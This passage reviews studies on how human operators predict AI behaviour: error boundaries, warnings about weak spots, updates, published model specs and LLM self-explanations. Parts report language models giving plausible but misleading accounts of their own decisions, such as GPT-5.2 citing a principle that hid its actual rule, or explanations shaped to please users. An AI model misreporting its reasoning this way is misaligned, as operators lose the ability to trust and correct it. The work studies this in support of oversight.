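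This is because people did not have to reproduce GPT-4o's computation. They already know how a news report differs from an opinion, and they think to look for this difference in political posts. Once they suspected that the feed favored facts, they could judge a new post themselves and expect the model to agree, much as Dennett's chess player does with the computer. Hardly anyone thinks to look at commas. Their share of a post's punctuation is also hard to see at a glance, since a post with one comma and one period has a higher share (50%) than a post with three commas and five other marks (37.5%).

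This distinction between complexity for the computer and complexity for the person also suggests when an explanation would help. The principle-level explanation "Posts whose punctuation is mostly commas come first" would give participants the one thing they lacked. For the ranking that combines likes, retweets and views, people would need the formula and time to use it. For the ranking with random changes, no rule would tell them which posts had moved. These are inferences from the theory, because Popowski and colleagues gave no participants an explanation.

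### Good predictions from wrong rules

Some people predicted well with the wrong rule. One woman got 87% right by putting the shorter post first, although the algorithm she saw used the formula with likes, retweets and views. Two people who saw a ranking by first-person pronouns predicted it almost perfectly after deciding that it put posts from 15 to 17 days ago lower. Overall, 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm.

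They succeeded because features of the posts were correlated. In the pairs for the likes algorithm, the post with more likes always had more replies, retweets and views too. Ranking by writing quality and ranking by inoffensiveness gave the same order in 85% of pairs. In an earlier version of the study, people did unexpectedly well on likes divided by views, a ranking that Popowski and colleagues had classified as not compact. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without the correlations people had been relying on, and the researchers left this algorithm out of the final study.

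A correlated rule may be good enough for someone scrolling through a feed, but relying on one is riskier for an operator because the correlation can break without warning, as it did when the hospital's new scanner stopped printing the mark.

Popowski and colleagues also limit their theory to predicting behavior. They write that in many cases "detecting errors requires an understanding of the internals", because users need to know what the algorithm does when it fails to achieve its aim. A person who predicts GPT-4o's ratings by judging the posts herself will be wrong wherever the model misjudges a post.

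Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, used a set of pictures on which an image classifier made enough mistakes to reveal this problem. They asked 149 people to predict whether the classifier would label each picture as being about baseball. The classifier got 14 of the 20 pictures in each block right, so someone who recognized every picture and always expected the classifier to be right would score 14. After two blocks with feedback on every picture, people averaged only 12.8 on the third.

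In the last two blocks, another group also saw the four pictures most similar to the current one according to the classifier's own features. They averaged 14.3 on the last block, significantly better than the other group but barely better than if they had always predicted success. They did better when the similar pictures belonged to the category the classifier would choose. The extra pictures also reduced their own accuracy at labeling from about 99% to 93%. Showing operators the cases a classifier treats as similar may therefore help them predict its behavior a little better but make them less able to correct it.

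### Errors that people can learn

If a system always fails on the same kind of input, an operator can learn to anticipate its errors without understanding its internals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The paper writes this boundary as a function f(x), which is true if the system is right about input x and false otherwise. The operator has their own version, m(x), which is true for the inputs on which they trust the system. To rely on the system appropriately, the operator needs m(x) to match f(x).

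Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary using a game set on an assembly line. Players had to decide whether objects of different shapes, sizes and colors were defective, and a program called Marvin recommended an answer. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that computed the right answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so players couldn't succeed by getting better at the task itself and had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

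For each version of the game, Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people online and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. This may also have removed people who tried to learn the boundary and failed, so the scores may overstate how easy it was to learn.

Players scored higher when one condition described the errors, such as "red and square", than when two did, such as "red and square, or small and round". They generally scored lower when the objects had more features. Even a simple boundary took time to learn. For one player, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. She learned to distrust the red ones first and the blue ones later, and needed about 45 rounds to realize that color did not matter. A one-line description of the errors could have prevented most of her losses.

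The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that met the condition and on no others, players' choices still improved over time. When it erred on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, players improved very little and made the best choice only about half the time.

The payment scheme may explain part of that last result. Accepting a recommendation outside the condition earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never erred there. Someone who computed every answer therefore lost only a cent on each of these objects. The experiment can't show whether the boundary was hard to learn or whether participants had too little reason to learn it.

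Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing the system with the more learnable errors when two are about equally accurate, and sometimes even when it is slightly less accurate. The evidence comes from a game with colored shapes, and in July 2026 *Navigating AI Errors* still described research comparing different patterns of AI errors as scarce. But *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a combat game, in which researchers had planted a failure in the AI that fought for the player. For example, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this knew when to switch the AI off, and they could also keep using it by moving their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner.

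### What a known weakness is worth

Suppose an operator would otherwise follow the system everywhere. If she learns about one weak region and handles those cases herself, her accuracy rises by

gain = share of cases in the region × (her accuracy there − the system's accuracy there).

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 X-rays into "urgent" and "not urgent". It is right about 95% of the 900 X-rays of adults but only 40% of the 100 X-rays of children. A radiologist is right about 85% of both. If she always follows the program, 855 + 40 = 895 X-rays are sorted correctly. If someone tells her about the program's errors on children's X-rays and she reads those herself, the total is 855 + 85 = 940, which is more than either she or the program would get right alone. The gain over always following the program is 0.10 × (0.85 − 0.40), or 4.5 percentage points.

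The formula also shows when a true description will be useless. She gains nothing from it if she is no better than the program on children's films, or if she had already noticed the problem and stopped following the program on those films.

### Telling people where a system fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested descriptions of this kind with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw a program's answers, and 25 saw the answers and warnings about where the program performed poorly. The researchers later excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check.

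The program's answers were simulated so that everyone saw the same number of mistakes. It answered 19 of 20 ordinary items correctly, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, although participants were told it was 90%. For the reviews, the weak groups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were two wren species and two woodpecker species that are easy to confuse. Participants might be warned that the program was 20% accurate for this type of item, or that it confused two species 80% of the time.

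| Task | People with answers and warnings, compared with people working alone | Compared with the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | About 14 points more accurate | Less accurate |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | More accurate, as were people working alone |
| Birds | About 8 points more accurate | More accurate |

The most relevant comparison is with people who saw the program's answers but no warnings. Against this group, the warnings made no significant overall difference on any task, though with groups of 25, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The warnings helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the program's answers did worse on them than people working alone, and the warnings removed this harm.

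The results for satellite images fit the formula. People were about 90% accurate without help and corrected the program's mistakes without being warned about them, so warnings could add little.

On the hotel reviews, participants failed to use information they had been given. There are only two possible answers, so reversing the answers of a program that is right 20% of the time gives 80% accuracy. Someone who knew nothing about hotel reviews could have followed the program on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the two groups where it was usually wrong, getting 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants did not match the program's own 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the program even when they knew it was probably wrong. Telling them "Usually wrong about reviews like this, so choose the opposite" might have worked better than giving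 a percentage.

Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that warnings about the weak groups made people rely more on the program elsewhere. This is plausible, since errors seem less threatening when people know where they are confined, but the supporting differences were significant only compared with people who had no program. The warnings did not significantly change how much people trusted the program, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

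### Lessons before the work begins

Someone has to attach a warning to each case, and operators may stop reading warnings that appear too often. The alternative is to teach operators the system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants looked at examples and described for themselves where a program did unusually well or badly. Only half gave accurate descriptions, and those who did performed significantly better afterward.

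Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had a computer find and describe the regions. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect people's answers without the program and record when they choose to follow it.
2. Search for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by relying on the program more, or less, than they already do.
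3. Have a language model describe what sets each group apart.
4. Find cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and have the language model revise it.

One description produced this way was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions". Each description comes with a rule to use the program's answer or ignore it for the group of cases it describes. In a lesson, a person tries one case from the group, learns whether they and the program were right, and then sees the rule, the description and more examples. People repeat the lessons they got wrong.

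Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car, with 50 people in each experimental group and 20 photographs per condition. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI language model, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

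| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Program alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with program | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with program, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with program and rules on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with program and rules on screen, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, and people also answered faster. Showing the rules during the task, with or without lessons, did not significantly improve accuracy. On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. This may be because people were so much weaker than GPT-3.5 that they should have overruled it on few questions, in which case the formula would predict little gain.

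Everyone in the traffic-light study had also received a card listing the program's overall accuracy and its accuracy on different kinds of photograph. People who had only the card did no better with the program than without it. Part of the card could not have helped them. For example, it listed 62% accuracy for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% for those with none, but someone trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. By contrast, people can see whether a description such as "a clear highway at night" fits the photograph before they decide.

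It is less certain that the learned rules produced the gain, because practice with feedback may explain some of it. Another group practiced with feedback on cases from regions that an older method had found, but saw no descriptions or rules. They reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between them and the people who had the full lessons is small enough to be chance.

Cabrera and colleagues tested online workers on short, low-stakes tasks, as did Mozannar and colleagues. The gains they found may also not carry over to stronger systems. If a system improves and its operators don't, there will be fewer kinds of input on which they should overrule it, and finding them will take more test cases.

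### When the description goes out of date

A description of errors applies only to the version that someone tested. Suppose the hospital's developer retrains the X-ray program and fixes its problem with children, but the new version does badly on adults with metal implants. Of the 900 films of adults, 100 show metal implants, and the radiologist still reads 85% of each kind of film correctly.

| Films sorted correctly | Other adults (800) | Adults with implants (100) | Children (100) | Total (1,000) |
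|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program alone | 760 | 95 | 40 | 895 |
| Old program, radiologist reads children's films | 760 | 95 | 85 | 940 |
| New program alone | 760 | 60 | 95 | 915 |
| New program, radiologist still reads children's films | 760 | 60 | 85 | 905 |
| New program, radiologist reads implant films | 760 | 85 | 95 | 940 |

The update makes the program two percentage points more accurate, but the combined accuracy of the program and the radiologist falls from 94.0% to 90.5%. She now overrides it on children's films, where it is better than she is, and follows it on implant films, where it is worse. She would do better to ignore the old description and follow the program everywhere. With a new description, combined accuracy returns to 94.0%.

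*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) addresses how to update a system without violating its users' expectations. Bansal and colleagues summarize related experiments in which updating to a more accurate model could make people and the model perform worse together if the new model made errors where people had learned to trust the old one. They measure compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

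In the X-ray example, suppose that the new program keeps as many of the old correct answers as its totals allow, which is 860 of the 895. Its compatibility is then 96%. The 35 new errors are all in a group where the radiologist had good reason to rely on the program, but the overall score doesn't show this. The score therefore needs to be reported with a breakdown by the kinds of case that operators recognize.

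Developers can add a penalty for new errors of this kind during training, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. Cabrera and colleagues propose giving operators a new description with each update. Before writing it, someone must test the new version on enough films of each kind, including kinds that caused no trouble before. If the developer retests only children's films because they were the known weakness, nobody will find the problem with implants until patients have waited too long.

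## Published principles and self-explanations of language models

A hospital can list the kinds of X-ray it handles and test an X-ray-reading program on each. A language model accepts any text, so no list of weak spots will cover everything an operator might ask of it. General rules about the model's behavior could help, because an operator can apply them to untested cases. Developers publish such rules for their models, and the explanations that models generate for their own answers often imply rules too.

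### OpenAI's published rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes.

| Value | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Work out what people are trying to achieve and help them achieve it |
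| Harm minimization | Stay within firm safety limits and consider the likely consequences of its actions |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows and does, and admit uncertainty |
| Human agency | Help people understand their options and make their own choices |
| Care | Consider everyone affected, respect social and professional norms, and do reliable work |

The document also contains a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets limits, developers who build products on its models give instructions within them, and users give instructions within the developers' limits.

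Suppose a hardware store builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it to discuss only the store's products. The store is the developer in OpenAI's terms, and the operator is a supervisor who watches the chats and decides when to take over. If a customer asks for help translating a letter, the supervisor can predict from the chain of command that the assistant will decline. She can predict the same for requests for poems or homework help, even if she has never seen the assistant handle either.

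Suppose the store plans to cut the price of its drills next week and has told the assistant to keep this secret. A customer asks whether today is a good time to buy a drill. The chain of command gives the assistant a reason to stay silent, but telling the customer would respect human agency by letting them choose to wait. Honesty rules out the answer "Yes, our prices never change", but it is less clear whether it rules out a cheerful remark that drills are selling fast. The supervisor might reasonably guess that the assistant will decline to discuss future prices, which would keep the secret without a lie. She can't derive this from the five values, though, because they don't specify how much the assistant may leave unsaid. The full chain of command would help her more, but she would still have to judge what counts as misleading.

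The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Model Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach readers what to expect in difficult cases. Honesty, harm minimization and care would all favor telling the truth, for example, if a store told its assistant to call a dangerous drill safe. Readers would not learn from this case which value prevails when they conflict.

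OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. A value such as care applies almost everywhere, but it rarely allows the definite predictions that a detailed rule gives in the few cases the rule covers. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. To predict a model that works this way, an operator has to ask what a sensible person with these values would do, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

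### From intended to actual behavior

A model might not follow its developer's published rules. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. Published rules are still some evidence of what a model will do. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behavior.

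OpenAI began measuring how well its models followed an earlier version of the Model Spec. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes tests with routine and complex scenarios and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. It reports that early results showed improvement. Such tests measure how well a model follows the rules, but an operator's ability to predict the model also depends on whether she reads those rules correctly.

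Suppose the model does what a rule requires in a share f of cases, and the reader correctly works out what the rule requires in a share r. If there are only two possible responses and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the share of cases she predicts correctly is

f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r).

In easy cases, f might be 0.95 and r 0.90, so the reader would predict the model's behavior correctly 86% of the time. In conflicts, f might be 0.80 and r 0.60, which gives 56%, little better than guessing. Even if the model always followed the rule, accuracy in conflicts would rise only to 60%, because the reader would still misread the rule in four cases out of ten.

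Measuring how much the rules help operators would require a different experiment from OpenAI's. One group would read the rules and another would not, and both would predict the model's responses to the same requests, including some in which the rules conflict. The second group is needed for comparison because many people would expect a shop's assistant to refuse to translate letters even if they had not read the rules.

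### A planted limitation that explanations did not reveal

The other source of rules is the model's self-explanations, the reasons it gives for its answers. A model can write its reasoning before the answer, as a "chain of thought", or justify the answer afterward. If it writes that it rejected a loan because the applicant's debts exceed half their income, an operator can apply the same test to the next applicant.

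*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models may give coherent but misleading reasons for their answers, for example to please the user. A model can also give different answers and reasons when asked the same question again, so a single explanation is weak evidence of how it usually decides.

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) showed how a system's explanations can hide a limitation. The experiment used systems that answer questions about pictures and add a short explanation. For half of the items, the researchers secretly gave the system a grayscale copy of the picture, while participants saw it in color. They selected pictures for which the system answered correctly in color but not in grayscale. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations.

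For one question, the system had to identify the season shown in a picture. It correctly answered "summer" for the color version, but for the grayscale version it answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. The grayscale picture contained no green, but trees are usually green, so guessing their color made it look as if the system could see color.

Participants rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the grayscale items, across all the systems.

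| Ability | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing colors | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognizing shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognizing materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to expose the problem with color, so that the rating for color recognition would fall or stay the same. Instead, it rose along with all the others. The higher rating for shapes may be justified, since shapes remain visible in a grayscale picture, but the higher rating for color is a mistake. Even without explanations, people rated color recognition lowest of the four specific abilities, and explanations widened that gap only slightly.

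Each participant saw a mixture of systems, with and without color, and so had no chance to learn how any one of them behaved. The systems were also small by today's standards, and developers had trained them to imitate human-written explanations. Later studies of more capable language models have used predictions instead of ratings, with mixed results.

### One question and its variants

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested counterfactual simulation with 28 volunteers in a study published in January 2026. The procedure had five steps:

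1. The researchers asked a model a yes-or-no question and recorded its answer and explanation.
2. They changed the question in several ways and recorded the model's answer to each variant.
3. A participant saw the original question and answer, and predicted the model's answer to a variant.
4. The participant also saw the explanation and predicted again.
5. The researchers subtracted the accuracy of the first predictions from that of the second.

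One of Hong and Roth's example questions is "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and a variant replaces "car" with "sports car". Suppose the model answers "No, because a cheetah's top speed is about 110 kilometers an hour and most cars can go faster." This answer and the other three variants below are invented, but they follow the study's methods.

| Change | Variant | Prediction from the explanation |
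|---|---|---|
| Related word | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? | No, because sports cars are faster still |
| Different quantity | Could a cheetah outrun some cars? | Yes, because "most" leaves some slower cars |
| Added fact | Given that a cheetah accelerates faster than most cars, could it outrun a car? | No, because the reason given was top speed |
| Changed assumption | If the car were not on an open road but in a traffic jam, could a cheetah outrun it? | Unclear, because the model may compare top speeds or actual speeds |

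A participant without an explanation who repeats the original "No" will probably be right about the sports car. The explanation helps only when it corrects a prediction that would otherwise be wrong, as it might for "some cars".

The model in the human study was GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Participants' accuracy rose by two percentage points.

| How the researchers changed the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
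|---|---|---|
| Different quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Added fact | 76% | 82% |
| Related word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Variants that language models wrote more freely | 53% | 53% |
| All variants | 61% | 63% |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If participants changed more than about 60 of their predictions after seeing the explanations, that gain would not be statistically significant. Participants also always made their first prediction without the explanation, so part of the gain may come from considering the question a second time.

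Participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. As in the 2024 experiment, explanations changed people's impressions more than was warranted. When the question's assumption changed, participants did worse than chance, with or without an explanation.

The participants' written comments help explain the uneven results. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition they hadn't covered. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and could not tell what would happen if one changed. Some explanations also led people away from correct predictions. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly expected the model to judge police work dangerous.

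### Structured questions and surprising mistakes

Self-explanations did better in a larger study in which the readers were other language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from standard datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Each case was a short profile with a yes-or-no question, and in most of the datasets the two profiles in a pair differed in at most two features. If a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient but not in another who differed only in age, for example, a good explanation of the first diagnosis would mention age.

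Five other models predicted the answers with and without the explanation. Because a reader who is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 36.5%.

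About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An operator who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, which the explanation did not mention.

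Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. This lowered the normalized gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so readers kept roughly nine-tenths of the benefit even though the second model had no access to the first model's workings. Mayne and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but most of the benefit seems to come from a plausible account of why someone would give that answer.

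Such an account should fail when a model behaves oddly, and Karvonen and colleagues selected odd behavior for their August 2026 study. Besides testing internal features as aids to prediction, they asked two Qwen models, one small and one large, to explain their behavior. Five other models then predicted whether various edits to the prompt would change that behavior. Reading the explanations did not improve their predictions.

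The researchers then trained both models on reports of earlier investigations, which listed the causes of a behavior, the experiments that supported them and the hypotheses that had failed. After this training, the models' explanations helped weaker readers but made stronger ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behavior, and these were often wrong.

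The same explanation can improve one reader's predictions and worsen another's. Suppose it points to the right prediction 70% of the time, and readers always follow it. Someone who would have been right 60% of the time without it gains ten percentage points, while someone who would have been right 85% of the time loses fifteen. An experienced operator who knows a model well could lose accuracy in this way.

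Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the type of task. A patient's profile has a fixed set of named features, and the model chooses between two answers. If an explanation names the deciding feature, the reader knows what to look for in the next profile. In an open-ended conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause. In one of the August examples, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Google's Gemma 3 looked up a channel called "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, because it had copied a default value from the description of an unrelated tool. Most people asked to explain this choice would wrongly attribute it to the streamer's fame.

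The choice of cases probably matters too. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary cases, in which models often decide for the reasons a sensible person would give. The normalized gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Both tasks were structured, so a structured format does not by itself ensure a large gain. A clinic that uses a model to screen standard patient records has more reason to consult the model's self-explanations than an engineer who wants to know why a coding agent behaved strangely.

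### When the reader is another language model

Researchers use language models as readers of explanations because they can run thousands of tests cheaply. But a model may predict correctly without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found strong signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They asked language models to predict how text classifiers would label new texts, for instance whether a classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's.

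The classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so a reader that always gave the true label would score about 50%. On several datasets, readers scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the category names. To reach 70%, a reader that was right about every text the classifier labeled correctly would also have to reproduce 40% of the classifier's errors. These readers had seen no explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions, so they must have made many of the same mistakes simply by attempting the task themselves.

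Adding explanations changed few predictions. In the biography test, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth", while another listed academic terms such as "Professor" as evidence against the dentist category. The two methods had the same average scores.

Some researchers try to prevent this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then do well just by revealing the hidden names. They wrote one that linked Class_0 to "surgeon" and contained nothing about how the classifier made decisions, and it beat every genuine method of the same type. They recommend including an explanation like this as a control, along with more cases that the classifier gets wrong and tasks that the reader cannot easily solve alone.

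The models used as readers in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may behave differently. People can take the same shortcut, as when a radiologist predicts a program's output by making her own diagnosis.

The finding affects the two larger studies differently. Mayne and colleagues compared the same readers with and without explanations. A reader that ignored the explanations would have shown no gain, so the shortcut can't have produced their positive result, though it may have made the gain look smaller. In the August study, the shortcut could explain part of the missing benefit from the untrained models' explanations. It can't explain why the trained models' explanations made strong readers worse, because explanations can't mislead readers that ignore them.

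An explanation that helps a model reader contains useful information, but people may not find it. In Hong and Roth's tests, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, but by only two for people. The procedure may account for part of this difference, since the models could label an answer impossible to infer, while people had to guess. But even on the same questions, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% if both guessed at random.

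## Experiments that compare explanations by cause and by purpose

Experimenters usually compare people who received an explanation with people who did not, which can't show whether another kind of explanation would have helped more. Few experiments directly compare explanations by cause with explanations by purpose. Lombrozo and Gwynne's experiment with speckled plants showed that the kind of explanation affects what people infer about new cases, but none of those inferences was right or wrong. Five studies from 2019 to 2026 are closer to the operator's situation. They concern a game-playing agent, cars in traffic, a writing assistant, a board game and a text classifier. The researchers did not all mean the same thing by "mechanistic" or "functional", so each comparison needs checking before it is used as evidence for either kind of explanation.

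### Attention maps and reward bars

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two ways of explaining such an agent to people who had never taken a course in AI. They built a small strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and must attack something in one of four quarters of a map. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are harmed.

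The agent estimates how many points each possible attack will eventually bring. It makes a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and adds them:

value of an attack = Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₄ + Q₅ + Q₆.

It then chooses the attack with the highest total. "Reward bars" show the separate estimates for every possible attack. This example uses invented numbers and only three kinds of reward.

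| Points the agent expects from | Attacking fort A | Attacking fort B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +40 | +50 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +60 | +80 |
| Harming friendly forts | −20 | −65 |
| Total | 80 | 65 |

The agent attacks fort A. The bars show that fort B is more valuable, but that the agent avoids it because it predicts that attacking B would do more harm to its own side. Someone who sees only the attack might conclude that A is the more valuable target.

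The other explanation was a set of saliency maps, which show how much each object affects the agent's estimates. A program makes them by changing one property of an object, for example by lowering its health by 30% or turning it from a friend into an enemy, and recalculating the estimates. The more an estimate changes, the brighter the object appears on the map.

Reward bars are closest to a functional explanation because they show what the agent is trying to gain and avoid. They also describe part of the mechanism, since the agent chooses by adding up these numbers. The saliency maps describe a different part, showing which inputs matter but not how the network turns them into estimates. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps for game-playing agents. They found that the explanations people derive from the maps are often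 subjective and unfalsifiable, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. This criticism applies somewhat less to the maps in Anderson and colleagues' game, because each one records the effect of a specific, meaningful change.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

Anderson and colleagues divided 124 students into four groups, which saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decision points, the students predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic ideas, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

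Students who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but students who saw only one did not. Students who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, did significantly better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The reported test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.46 standard deviations for the bars and 0.31 for the maps. The study was too small to distinguish these two effects, so it doesn't show that the bars worked and the maps did not. Seeing both gave an advantage of about 0.74, close to the sum of the two. Each display therefore seems to have helped separately, and there is no sign that combining them added a benefit beyond their separate effects.

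The students' written responses support this. Of the 46 who mentioned that the agent tries to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. This was one of the four basic ideas, so the grading favored students who could see the agent's score. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaves differently near death, 10 had seen the maps.

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's predictions. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit its own allies, and it learned to predict the resulting penalties. After training it stopped attacking at random but went on predicting the penalties, even for attacks on enemies. Only eight students noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. The student with the best description worked out that the agent predicted some benefit from its own destruction, because if it survived in poor health, it might end up with only allies left to attack.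 Someone who knew only that the agent was trying to score points would not have expected this.

No group consistently predicted the agent's actions best, and no group's accuracy improved over the session. At two decision points, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these points, every student who had only the bars was wrong, apparently because they underestimated how much the agent's own health mattered. At three other points, students with both explanations did worst and students with neither did best. One student with no explanation correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while some students with both tried to account for everything they had seen. Students with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the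 other three groups combined.

So the group that could describe the agent best was sometimes the worst at predicting it. Operators have to predict what an agent will do in a particular situation, and a correct list of its priorities doesn't show which one will prevail there. An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also found little benefit for prediction. People predicted a Pac-Man agent's behavior equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots.

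### Why the car stopped

Anderson and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, but Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked members of the public to write them. Each of the 54 participants watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, in which a blue car did something like merge, brake or give way, and answered four questions about each. One question asked only for a description. The others asked how the situation had influenced the car (mechanistic), why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual).

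Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. In one animation, the car turns right at a building that blocks its view and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The table lists paraphrases of some explanations of this scene, with their average quality ratings out of 5.

| Question | Rated highly | Rated poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed directions (2.1) |
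| Mechanistic | The waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.8) | The crossing influenced it a bit (2.0) |
| Counterfactual | Without the pedestrians, it could have sped up right away (4.3) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit someone (2.1) |

Across all the scenes, mechanistic and purpose explanations did about equally well, and both did slightly better than counterfactual ones (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09). Good and bad answers to the same question differed far more than answers to different questions did (see table).

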